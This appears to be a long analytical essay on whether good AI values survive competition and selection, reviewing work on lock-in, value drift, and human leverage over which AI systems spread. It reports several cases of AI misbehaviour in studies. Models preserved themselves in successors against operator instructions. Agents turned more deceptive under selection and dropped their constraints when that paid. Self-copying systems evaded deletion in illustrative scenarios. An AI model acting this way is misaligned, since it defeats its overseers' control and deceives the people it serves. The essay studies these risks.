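Locusts are only the clearest example of how competition can favor some values over others. Agents with good values may be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or to use strategies that cause suffering, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to consider whether they are making a moral mistake while others press ahead. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

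One listener objected that such differences could just as easily favour good values, since bad agents have commitments and vulnerabilities too. Carlsmith conceded that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose the most troublesome rival from all possible sets of values, and actual competition might never produce a locust. He still sees a pressure in that direction, because agents that come to want power and resources for their own sake may have a small advantage over those that want them for something else. Selection could then produce agents that are partly locusts, even if nobody built a complete one. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness, since, in Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

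Another reply is that defence may be easier than attack. If a group can easily keep a galaxy it already holds, locusts will get only what they reach first. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone feels confident about the military balance in space. Easy defence also wouldn't settle who gets unclaimed galaxies, and the same reader worried that a race to launch space probes would favour people who didn't stop to reflect.

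A world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent and perhaps conscious. Millidge's argument that competition produced human values gives some further hope. But concern for the weak seems unlikely to help an agent expand. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require some restraint on competition, though he finds that restraint frightening too.

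### Could anyone lock values in?

If lock-in is possible, competition might matter only for a while. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his blog series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a fuller case in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

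Digital minds could pass on their values more reliably than people do, partly because they can be copied exactly. People die, forget things and can't read their children's minds. A digital mind could keep a perfect copy of itself and later ask the copy whether it still approved of what its successors were doing.

An AI system that never changes will eventually fall behind rivals that do. To keep up without losing its values, it has to carry them over into minds that work differently and face situations the original never met. For example, a rule about protecting people doesn't settle whether a copied or merged mind counts as a person. Current neural networks also have no separate part that contains their values, so engineers can't keep the values and replace everything else.

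Error correction deals with accidental damage. If each stored copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next repair, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of losing the bit to about 3 in a million. Eleven copies reduce it to less than 1 in a quadrillion. Preserving data for a very long time therefore takes few extra copies. However, redundancy does not stop a successor from reading the stored values correctly and then interpreting them in a way the original would have rejected. Catching that requires judgement, and a slow or limited judge would hold the successor back.

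Institutions run by AI could also be far more durable than human ones. Their staff wouldn't age, and they could replace any member that departed from the original values. Such an institution would still need enough power to stop everyone else from competing with it. It would also have to control competition among its own departments, since they might come to favour whatever won them larger budgets. If it suppressed all internal competition, it might stagnate and become easier for an outsider to defeat.

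Lock-in is therefore a large disadvantage while competition is fierce, and a much smaller one for a party that has already won. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, which is plausible for a singleton. The locked-in values would then be those that had done well in the preceding competition, much like the locked copies in Harris's model.

### Path dependence

Values can also last without anyone locking them in. Birds, bats, horses and humans all inherited a four-limbed body plan from a common ancestor hundreds of millions of years ago, and their lineages have kept it through harsh competition ever since. Four limbs may not be the best number, but later evolution had to build on a body that already had them. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on where it started or on what happened early on.

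Among AI systems, path dependence could come from the need to deal with one another. In the example in which a rival grows by 6 per cent and the majority by 5 per cent, suppose that systems with the same values find it easier to trade and trust each other. This adds up to 4 percentage points to a system's growth, in proportion to how common its own values are. If *y* is the rival group's share of all resources, the growth rates in per cent are

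majority: 5 + 4(1 − *y*)  rival: 6 + 4*y*

At the start, the majority grows by 8.96 per cent and the rival by 6.04 per cent, so the rival's share of resources shrinks towards zero. Its share would grow only if it started above 37.5 per cent. The early majority therefore wins, even though growth would be slightly faster if everyone held the rival's values.

This protection fails against a rival that would grow by 10 per cent on its own, because such a rival would win from any starting share. It also covers only values that affect how systems deal with one another. Trading partners might insist on honesty but care very little about what an honest system eventually does with its resources.

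Path dependence is a middle position between lock-in and the view that competition erases the initial values. It suggests that distant AI systems will inherit a good deal from the early ones, but that no one can be sure a particular value will be inherited. It also gives some reason to doubt that one arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, will take over the universe. An AI with that goal would have to preserve it through the same redesigns, and would face the same competitive disadvantage for doing so.

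### Do trained values persist today?

Researchers have begun to test whether an AI system's values survive further training. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pretraining), then shape its behaviour in several further stages (post-training). *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sets the model's values early in post-training. Later training on people's preferences between answers changed those values very little.

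Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove values that training had instilled. Using survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, they trained 11 versions of a model, ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers brought every version back to the middle. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, changed the versions little unless the new data leaned clearly the other way. For some versions, reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture of data. This is probably because the method learns from differences in reward among a model's own answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces few such differences.

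Earlier training also left traces that a simple test of opinions would have missed. Liu and colleagues used an intervention meant to override a model's preference. It flipped 10 per cent of the answers in versions that had started neutral and become Republican, but only 2 per cent in versions that had been Republican throughout.

Some values fade even when nobody is trying to remove them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the advantage had disappeared.

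Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had more lasting success in *Alignment Pretraining*. About 1 per cent of their model's pretraining text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The model then went through the same post-training as an ordinary model, on millions of conversations. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The effect may have lasted longer partly because Tice and colleagues added more than 5 billion tokens (fragments of words), while Brazilek and Tidmarsh added about 5 million. Bad examples had a less lasting effect. After post-training, a model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one.

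Models can also pass values on to other models. When Liu and colleagues used their politically slanted models as teachers, the student models picked up the slant even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models that had some influence over how a successor was built. Base models left those decisions to the human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that had learned to identify with something a successor could share, such as a goal or a family of models, made the successor a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 per cent of the time, against the operator's instructions. A tendency like this could make values more stable, but it would preserve whatever values the model had, including any its developers had not intended.

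Selection puts more direct pressure on values than ordinary training does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that adapt through experience after release. Agents that initially followed their constraints abandoned them when breaking them brought better results, and the behaviour could spread as other agents imitated it.

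Selection can also narrow a population quickly. In the simulated arithmetic market run by Pilgrim and colleagues, each population began with 20 agents. When the market charged for long answers, in 8 of 10 runs all the agents that survived 25 rounds descended from a single founder. This never happened in the comparison group without selection, where an average of about 7 founding lines survived. When the market fined agents for wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 94 per cent and about 5 lines survived. Any value that only one founder held would probably have disappeared in the market that charged for length, even if it didn't affect how long answers were.

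The most detailed measurements come from *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from 2026. It gave two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to each question, an AI judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. Two quantities largely determined what happened next. Spread is how much the six answers differed in the value being measured, and agreement is how closely the judge's preferences tracked that value. Their product gives the expected change in a round:

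change in value ≈ spread × agreement

Suppose a model chooses the risky gamble 40 per cent of the time, the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5. The formula adds the product of spread and agreement, 0.15, to the starting rate, so the expected rate after one round is 55 per cent. If the judge is indifferent to risk, or if all six answers are equally risky, the product is zero and the formula predicts no change. This product plays the same role as the selection term in the Price equation.

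Measurements from the first round predicted a model's final value with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for assuming no change. Most of the change happened in the early rounds. In one run, a value had stopped changing because the answers had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model made it change again. In another, replacing the judge with one that always preferred the safest answer reversed a rise in risk-taking that had nearly reached the top of the scale.

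These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer values under selection, but the loops were short, the models were small, and each of those two interventions was tried only once. The project also measured only two values, neither of which is much like concern for human welfare. Most of the forecasting error came from shifts in the judge's agreement as training changed the answers it chose from. In one set of runs that differed only by random seed, these shifts were enough to raise the value in some runs and lower it in others.

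## Can human support and control keep selection in favour of helpful AI?

Training can give AI systems good values that competition later weakens, but people have some influence over what competition rewards. While AI systems need human help to keep running, people can give more of it to the systems that have treated them well. Samuel Butler hoped that this kind of dependence would make machines kind. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this idea mathematically and find that dependence isn't enough, and that people must also direct their help to the AI systems that have benefited them.

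### Why dependence is not enough

In the model, a lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. In each generation, an instance can either do something that benefits people, such as providing a public health service, or put everything it earns into making more instances like itself. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Helping people reduces an instance's normal growth by a fraction *c*.

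Instances of one lineage share weights, hardware and suppliers, so they can all fail together. A flaw in the weights, a power shortage or a government order might stop every one of them in the same week. This happens with probability *p* in each generation, and the instances then survive only if someone restores them. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their support. An instance that people restore leaves *hH* successors. The lineage may also have some ability to recover by itself, which adds *hA* successors for every instance. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* successors. On average, then, the numbers of successors are:

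| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | *s* × *hH* + *hA* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − *s*) × *hH* + *hA* | *m* |

Suppose helpful instances maintain the power grid so well that people can restore twice as much after every failure. That doubles *hH* for all lineages, including those that did nothing for the grid. If people also help without regard to who earned it (*s* = 0.5), both kinds of instance recover equally well, but the helpful ones still grow more slowly the rest of the time. With *c* at 0.10, the ratio of a lineage that always helps to a self-directed rival will fall to 35 per cent of its original value after ten normal generations. AI systems could therefore depend on people completely and gain from human prosperity while selection steadily removed the ones that contributed to it.

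Targeted support goes more often to helpful instances, so they leave more successors after a failure. This can make up for their slower growth in normal times.

### How much helpfulness selection favours

Lineages in the model differ in *f*, the share of their instances that help people. The simplest case is one where people never restore a self-directed instance and AI can't restore itself. The average logarithmic growth of a lineage per generation is then

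*p* log(*f* × *hH*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*))

which is highest when *f* equals *p*/*c*. If failures have a 2 per cent chance of happening in each generation and helping costs 10 per cent of growth, the best share is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. A lineage with no helpful instances grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage that always helps comes through failures best, but it pays the full cost in the other 98 per cent of generations, and the lineage with 20 per cent outgrows it by about 5 per cent a generation on average. Helpfulness works here as insurance, much like the mixed behaviour that selection favoured in Brennan and colleagues' model of tasks and rules.

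When people make mistakes and AI can partly restore itself, the share that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

where *r* = 2*s* − 1, the gap between a helpful instance's chance of support and a self-directed one's. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. The term with 1 − *s* subtracts the support that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the term with *hA*/*hH* subtracts what the lineage can do without people. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10, the formula gives:

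| Accuracy of human support (*s*) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's (*hA*/*hH*) | Helpful share (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | above 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

People lose this kind of influence while AI can still do much less restoring than they can. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, their influence disappears once AI can do about 13 per cent as much restoring as they can. Perfect accuracy raises that limit only to 20 per cent. If their accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, selection favours no helpfulness at all, however dependent the AI systems are.

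These figures assume that instances of a lineage act independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In that case, with the same *p* and *c*, people would have to be right more than 99.4 per cent of the time for selection to favour helping. Copies of a single model often behave alike, so this less hopeful case may be the more realistic one.

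### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward helpful AI when nothing has gone wrong, by giving it data, hardware or money. Suppose an instance that people support in a normal generation gains extra successors worth a fraction *B* of its usual number. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours helping all the time if

*rB* ≥ *c*

The condition for human support to keep selection in favour of helpful AI looks like Hamilton's rule, the condition for kin selection, with the accuracy of human support in place of relatedness. Here the benefit comes from people, but it must still go disproportionately to AIs with the helpful trait.

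If people are right 95 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.9, and a reward of about 11 per cent offsets a disadvantage of 10 per cent. Even a reward of 5 per cent raises the share of helpful AI in the example from 15 to 31 per cent. Once rewards offset the whole disadvantage, it no longer matters how rare failures are or how well AI can restore itself. But people must still have something AI systems can use, and enough of it to reward a growing population of them.

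Today's AI market looks more like this case than the one without rewards. Customers pay for AI that helps them, and the payments buy more computing power, so helping a customer usually has no net cost. The market does much less to encourage benefits nobody pays for, such as cleaner air or an honest public debate. It would also do less for people in general if AI systems came to earn most of their income from one another. And customers reward what they believe has helped them, which leaves room for the deception Harris models.

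### How support could break down

AI lineages could invest in their own recovery instead of earning human help. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping people brings back nine units of restoration if *hH* is 1. Selection favours helping people and no investment as long as spending on spare hardware and repair robots brings back less than that, but it switches entirely to investment once such spending brings back even slightly more. A gradual improvement in technology could therefore end AI helpfulness abruptly, even though the lineage gives up about 1.5 per cent of its normal growth for protection either way.

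Such investment might lead to what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines this as systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thought this plausible within five to ten years. In Lo and Zhao's model, human leverage would weaken long before AI became self-sufficient, because support without rewards stops working once AI has just a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

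Leverage could also weaken without any new technology. Suppose AI can do 1 per cent as much restoring as people can, and the helpful share is 13 per cent. If the AI population grows tenfold and people can't increase their total help, each instance gets a tenth as much. The ratio *hA*/*hH* then rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and the helpful share falls below 4 per cent. If AI can keep growing without people, helpfulness eventually disappears for good; otherwise, failures keep cutting the population back, and helpfulness may return. Not every kind of help is diluted this way, since a single software patch can repair any number of copies.

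People may also stop judging AI systems carefully, because doing so takes time and money and those who don't bother benefit from helpful AI just the same. Suppose that careful people are right 95 per cent of the time and everyone else supports AI systems at random. With *p* and *c* as before, selection favours no helpfulness unless careful people make more than 79 per cent of the decisions.

Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a heritable human trait that slightly reduces reproduction. If careful people share all the benefits with everyone else, the trait dies out no matter how common it was at first. If they keep enough of the benefits for themselves, it can spread, but only if a large enough share of people are careful to begin with. Human evolution is too slow for this to matter much, because AI may go through 25 to 120 generations during a single human one. The same problem could arise much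 faster among companies, where a firm that audits its AI suppliers has higher costs than competitors who rely on its findings. Societies often solve such problems by paying inspectors out of taxes, but the model doesn't include this option.

To restrict AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance argument to this ability too. If independence reduces people's growth by 30 per cent and AI has a 6 per cent chance of failing in each human generation, selection favours independence in only 20 per cent of people. The more reliable AI becomes, the fewer people stay independent. In a model of human skills in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), occasional AI failures similarly keep people more capable. The paper cites evidence that skills can fade quickly. After 12 weeks of using AI to look for growths in the bowel, doctors' detection rate without it was 21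 per cent lower.

### Some help may not be enough

Even if selection favours some helpfulness, people might not survive on it. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a rate of

*g* + *E*(*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*)

where *g* is the growth rate without AI, *b* is the benefit from helpful activity and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, the part in brackets eventually outweighs *g*, and people need *f* to be at least *d*/(*b* + *d*). That is one half if helpful activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm. With a helpful share of 14.6 per cent, it would have to do nearly six times as much good.

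If the helpful share stays too low and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model falls towards zero. The decline can reinforce itself, because fewer people can restore fewer AI systems, which gives AI even less reason to help. Human population growth can reinforce itself in the same way. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, chance determined the outcome, and people reached the safe side within ten human generations 52 per cent of the time. In one run that ended well, five shared failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In one that ended badly, there was only one failure, and AI became too abundant too soon.

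AI that can't restore itself at all is less dangerous in the model. When the human population declines, people can no longer repair the AI, so the next failures shrink the AI population and people recover. This keeps the human population from disappearing permanently, but it could still fall a long way before the AI population did.

Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming no rewards and complete dependence on people. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. Improving one condition usually didn't make up for the others. More accurate support raised the figure to 10 per cent, making helpfulness less burdensome raised it to 20 per cent, and a reward of 20 per cent raised it to 36 per cent. When they made support more accurate, helping less burdensome, failures more frequent and the required share lower together, the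 figure was 99.7 per cent. These are not probabilities of human survival, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of values for illustration, and the original ranges include people who support AI almost at random.

### Controlling which systems spread

Besides offering support, people decide which AI systems to fund, train and release, and they can restrict the ones that seem self-directed. In the model, this control can make real helpfulness the most successful behaviour even when support alone wouldn't.

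Control works less well when evaluators make mistakes. If a penalty is weak, a self-directed system may still do better by accepting it than by helping people. A very strong penalty also harms helpful systems that evaluators have misjudged, and it increases the advantage of systems that only appear to comply or that spread beyond the evaluators' reach. Penalties therefore favour real helpfulness only when they are moderately strong, and if evaluation is poor enough, no penalty does, however harsh.

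Control may also end, either because governments relax it or because AI systems become able to spread without permission. The population then moves towards the helpful share that the remaining human support favours, whatever the share was under control. If that support no longer favours helping at all, the least helpful systems that still exist take over. People could therefore keep some benefit from control after it ends by making sure that no fully self-directed system exists at that point, but the benefit would last only until a person or an AI system designs a new one.

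This change could be slow enough to mislead people. In three sets of simulations where targeted support continued after control ended, the average helpful share was at least 87 per cent over the first human generation, but it eventually fell to between 20 and 48 per cent. The fall typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. It might happen much faster in reality, since the simulated systems couldn't learn, and Lo and Zhao found in their comparison of different kinds of evolution that inherited learning can greatly speed up adaptation.

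Some systems may resist the change because of what they have already learned. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that counts how often its environment has rewarded completing a task and how often it has rewarded following a rule, and divides its choices accordingly. If people have rewarded the rule 80 times and the task 20 times, and later training rewards only the task, the counts become equal after 60 rounds. With starting counts of 800 and 200, this would take 600 rounds. But an agent that remembered only its last 100 rounds would forget all of its human training after 100 rounds of the later training, however long the human training had lasted.

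### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. Nobody has a record of the kind of failure they describe, so *p* is close to a guess, and the results are sensitive to it. If *p* were 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, support with 95 per cent accuracy would sustain no helpfulness without rewards. The figures also depend on how long a generation is, because *p* and *c* both apply to a single cycle.

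It's unclear whether shared failures would threaten a lineage's existence. Companies keep backup copies of their AI systems, so a system that fails may be running again the next day. The assumption that a lineage's existence is at stake is more plausible for a long ban, or for a loss of chips that would take years to replace. Even then, the model requires people to refrain from restoring profitable but harmful systems, which could be hard if businesses relied on them.

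Lo and Zhao mention other limitations. They specify the effect of AI on human population growth directly, without modelling how it would arise from production or the distribution of resources. They mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately when conditions change. They also define alignment by what AI systems do, and leave out systems that think about their own situation. Such a system might help people in order to earn their support, or it might try to make that support unnecessary. The model can't show which is more likely.

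The model's most serious gap may be its assumption about who provides support. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that human organisations influence which AI systems spread, but their model assumes that help comes from individuals who favour systems that benefit people. In practice, owners usually decide whether to repair a system, and they may care mostly about whether it benefits them. An AI that raised a company's profits by polluting a river would have a good chance of being restored. Support could then very accurately favour systems that benefit their owners, while being close to random with respect to whether they benefit anyone else.

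### Dependence as human leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence as institutions stop needing them. People deliberately guide economies, cultures and states by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems also serve people because they can't work without human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, the incentive to serve people weakens, even if no AI seeks power and each one does what its user asks.

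Their clearest examples concern states. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, so they had reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be less responsive for the same reason. It might also have AI police and soldiers that never refused an order, whereas human ones sometimes do.

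In the economy, people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages collapsed, people might still live comfortably on government payments or investments while controlling a shrinking share of resources. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people couldn't afford enough land, energy or food because AI systems had better-paying uses for them.

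They apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually been limited because they run out of followers. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas themselves, an ideology could keep growing even after it had harmed most of the people it reached.

Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. If the state supports people whose jobs have disappeared, they keep their incomes but rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

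Lo and Zhao's model helps identify what makes dependence valuable in these examples. Taxpayers and soldiers had leverage because they could respond to bad treatment by withholding what the state needed. Slave-owners also depended on the people they enslaved, but those people could rarely withhold their labour without facing violence, so the dependence protected them very little. Kulveit and colleagues are right to worry about the loss of dependence, but people could lose their leverage before that, while still supplying what AI systems need, if they no longer have any control over which systems get it.

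The accounts differ in what goes wrong. Lo and Zhao contrast AI that helps people with AI that serves only its own growth. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, an AI that faithfully cut its owner's wage bill would help the owner but weaken the position of workers in general. A population of obedient AI systems could produce that result even if none of them were self-directed.

People who are supposed to direct support may also come to rely on AI for their judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the humans in those teams have let AI distort their beliefs or replace their values, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even while humans were nominally doing it. People would also target their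 support less accurately, because AI would be influencing their opinions of which AI had helped them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment portray society as too passive. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, and they overlook how people interpret events, organise and fight back. Expectations alone can change behaviour, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise produce strong opposition long before the loss occurred.

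The objection also applies to part of Lo and Zhao's model. They include a feedback that slows the decline, because harm to people also harms AI that can't restore itself. But the model leaves out people's ability to see what is happening, form a movement and change the rules, which is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable. It is less clear that such a movement would succeed. Jedlička himself expects major conflict, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and countries that hold back on AI may lose ground to those that don't. Opposition would have more chance of working while AI systems still needed human workers, power stations and chip factories, because a threat to withhold them would still matter.

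## What could people do now to influence AI values in the long run?

People have made many proposals for keeping some influence over AI, and they disagree about which part of the argument is weakest. Some want to stop successful AI variants from spreading without permission. Others accept that AI systems will compete, and want to improve the starting population of systems or make humans better partners. A few accept that values will change and ask which changes people could welcome.

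### Limits on replication

An AI system that can't copy itself will spread only if people copy it. Müller and colleagues therefore call for complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems that can evolve, which would keep AI in the breeder scenario. Such control would undermine the premise that variants which gain more computing power will spread.

Müller and colleagues justify acting before the danger is certain by citing the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Complete control may not be cost-effective, however. A central authority would have to know where every capable AI system runs, which would require cooperation from chip owners, cloud companies and rival governments. It could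 do little about model weights that people have already downloaded, and it would have enormous power over which values AI systems held.

Control of unauthorised AI copies doesn't have to be complete to work. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, and the authorities delete copies after eight days on average. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and an outbreak of 1,000 copies will produce about 4,000 more before it dies out. But if the copies evolve to stay hidden for 12 days, each will leave an average of 1.2 successors, and their numbers will grow about sixfold in ten generations. The authorities would therefore have to improve at least as fast as the copies did.

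In the evolvability risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose, regulators would look for a working evolutionary loop by checking five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether versions come to differ, for instance because the system rewrites itself
- whether anything favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding deletion
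- whether the system can act on the outside world through a browser, rented computers or a robot

One proposal cites Continual Harness, a recent project in which an agent revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a single unbroken run. The proposal would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of such changes. It would also prohibit agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require each variant to carry a revocable digital signature.

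These rules are much easier to enforce than a general ban on evolution. But an ordinary coding agent with memory and access to a company's servers might already have several of the five properties, and Rana and Singh don't say how much evolvability is too much. Their rules would also do little about competition between companies. For example, if customers kept choosing the more persuasive version, a lineage could become more deceptive with every release even if its developer kept perfect records.

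### A population of mostly good systems

Millidge admits that he has no good answers for a world of many AI systems, but he tentatively suggests aligning as many of them as possible. Somebody will probably build an AI with a destructive goal, perhaps for fun, but the other systems will have strong reasons to band together and stop it. Different people will align AI systems to different values, but Millidge thinks the result could still be good enough for humans if those values overlap.

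This advice assumes that AI systems will compete and that people can't forecast the details. The reasoning is that seed values could still have more than a limited influence, because a good starting population could use its combined strength to stay good.

Overlapping values may be safer than identical ones. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of giving their systems a hidden flaw that makes them side with an aggressor. If the flaws arise independently, the chance that most of the developers' systems are flawed is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten copy the same training method and the flaw comes from that method, the chance is 1 in 10.

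A coalition could still fail to form. Suppose that stopping a dangerous AI takes 10 units of computing power and saves each of 64 other systems 1 unit. Together they would save far more than they used, but any system that acted alone would lose 9 units, so each might wait for another to act. They would need a way to split the 10 units among themselves, which is hard in large groups. The plan also requires the good systems to remain stronger than the outliers, and outliers that always grew slightly faster could eventually overtake them.

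### Legal rights for AI

Other proposals suggest that humans could be peers in coordination with AI systems. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that human-level AI systems will, by default, have goals that people don't want. They use game theory to argue that today's law would probably leave humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging.

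*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, which would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

Repeated trade might discourage an AI from attacking. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit from each trade, but could seize 50 units in an attack that would end all trade. If there is a 99 per cent chance of another trade after each one, it can expect 100 units from peace. An AI that could seize 200 units would do as well from peace only if that chance were at least 99.5 per cent. Rights might therefore keep the peace with moderately powerful AI systems, but fail with very powerful ones unless trade also became more valuable.

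AI systems would also have to believe that courts would enforce a contract against a human. If AI systems could own property, they could legally accumulate computing power, which is what fitness measures. So rights might make conflict less likely while speeding up the selection of AI systems that are good at making money.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing to give each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would have reason to stay loyal to such an arrangement, partly because it would protect them from one another. But this ownership would also prevent an authority from deleting unauthorised copies. The proposal leaves open how to count AI systems that can be copied. If every copy had a right to computing power, an AI could claim more of it by copying itself.

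Giving AIs legal rights doesn't have to rule out shutting them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances one party's rights against another's, and could allow an off-switch as long as the AI received due process. Switching off an AI without rights is procedurally simpler, but an AI that people can delete at any time may be less willing to cooperate with them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, which is not true of a human. A court could therefore suspend a dangerous system immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

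### Keeping people in the market

AI systems and people would also need markets where they could use such rights. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, language models cooperated far more when they could sign contracts or delegate to a mediator, so the design of these markets could matter a great deal. The signatures and independent logs that Rana and Singh want for safety could also tie a reputation to the agent that earned it. Markets could settle trades in batches, perhaps once a minute, so that a person's representative wouldn't lose every deal to an agent a few milliseconds faster.

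Rules like these work only if agents have a reason to use the markets that follow them. If an unregulated market is cheaper, trade may move there. Better tools for cooperation could also help AI systems collude against their human customers.

Millidge suggests making people themselves faster. He hopes brain-computer interfaces will let people share thoughts with AI directly instead of through language, since brains and neural networks seem to represent the world in somewhat similar ways.

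A faster connection would speed up communication but not thought. If a decision takes a person eight minutes of reading and typing and two minutes of thought, an instant link would cut the total from ten minutes to two. An AI that decides in a second would still be 120 times faster. The link might also let the person and the AI influence each other, and someone who relied on an AI for most of her thinking might no longer be a separate party whose interests the AI had to consider.

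### Restraining competition

Since Carlsmith's locusts would refuse any agreement to slow down, the remaining option is to prevent the competition. Carlsmith considers banning the creation of such agents and enforcing limits on reproduction, space settlement, technological progress or military build-up. The idea reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

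This would remove the conditions under which the most competitive variants take over. The enforcers would need to identify dangerous values before the agents holding them became strong. They would also have to keep their own values from drifting, while leaving room for growth and learning. Carlsmith isn't sure this is possible.

Even if central control is possible, it could go badly. People who call for it tend to imagine the version they would like best, but they might get a totalitarian regime, a stagnant monopoly that suppresses every newcomer, or a single world culture too rigid for people to notice its mistakes. Without central control, competition could gradually remove joy, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness.

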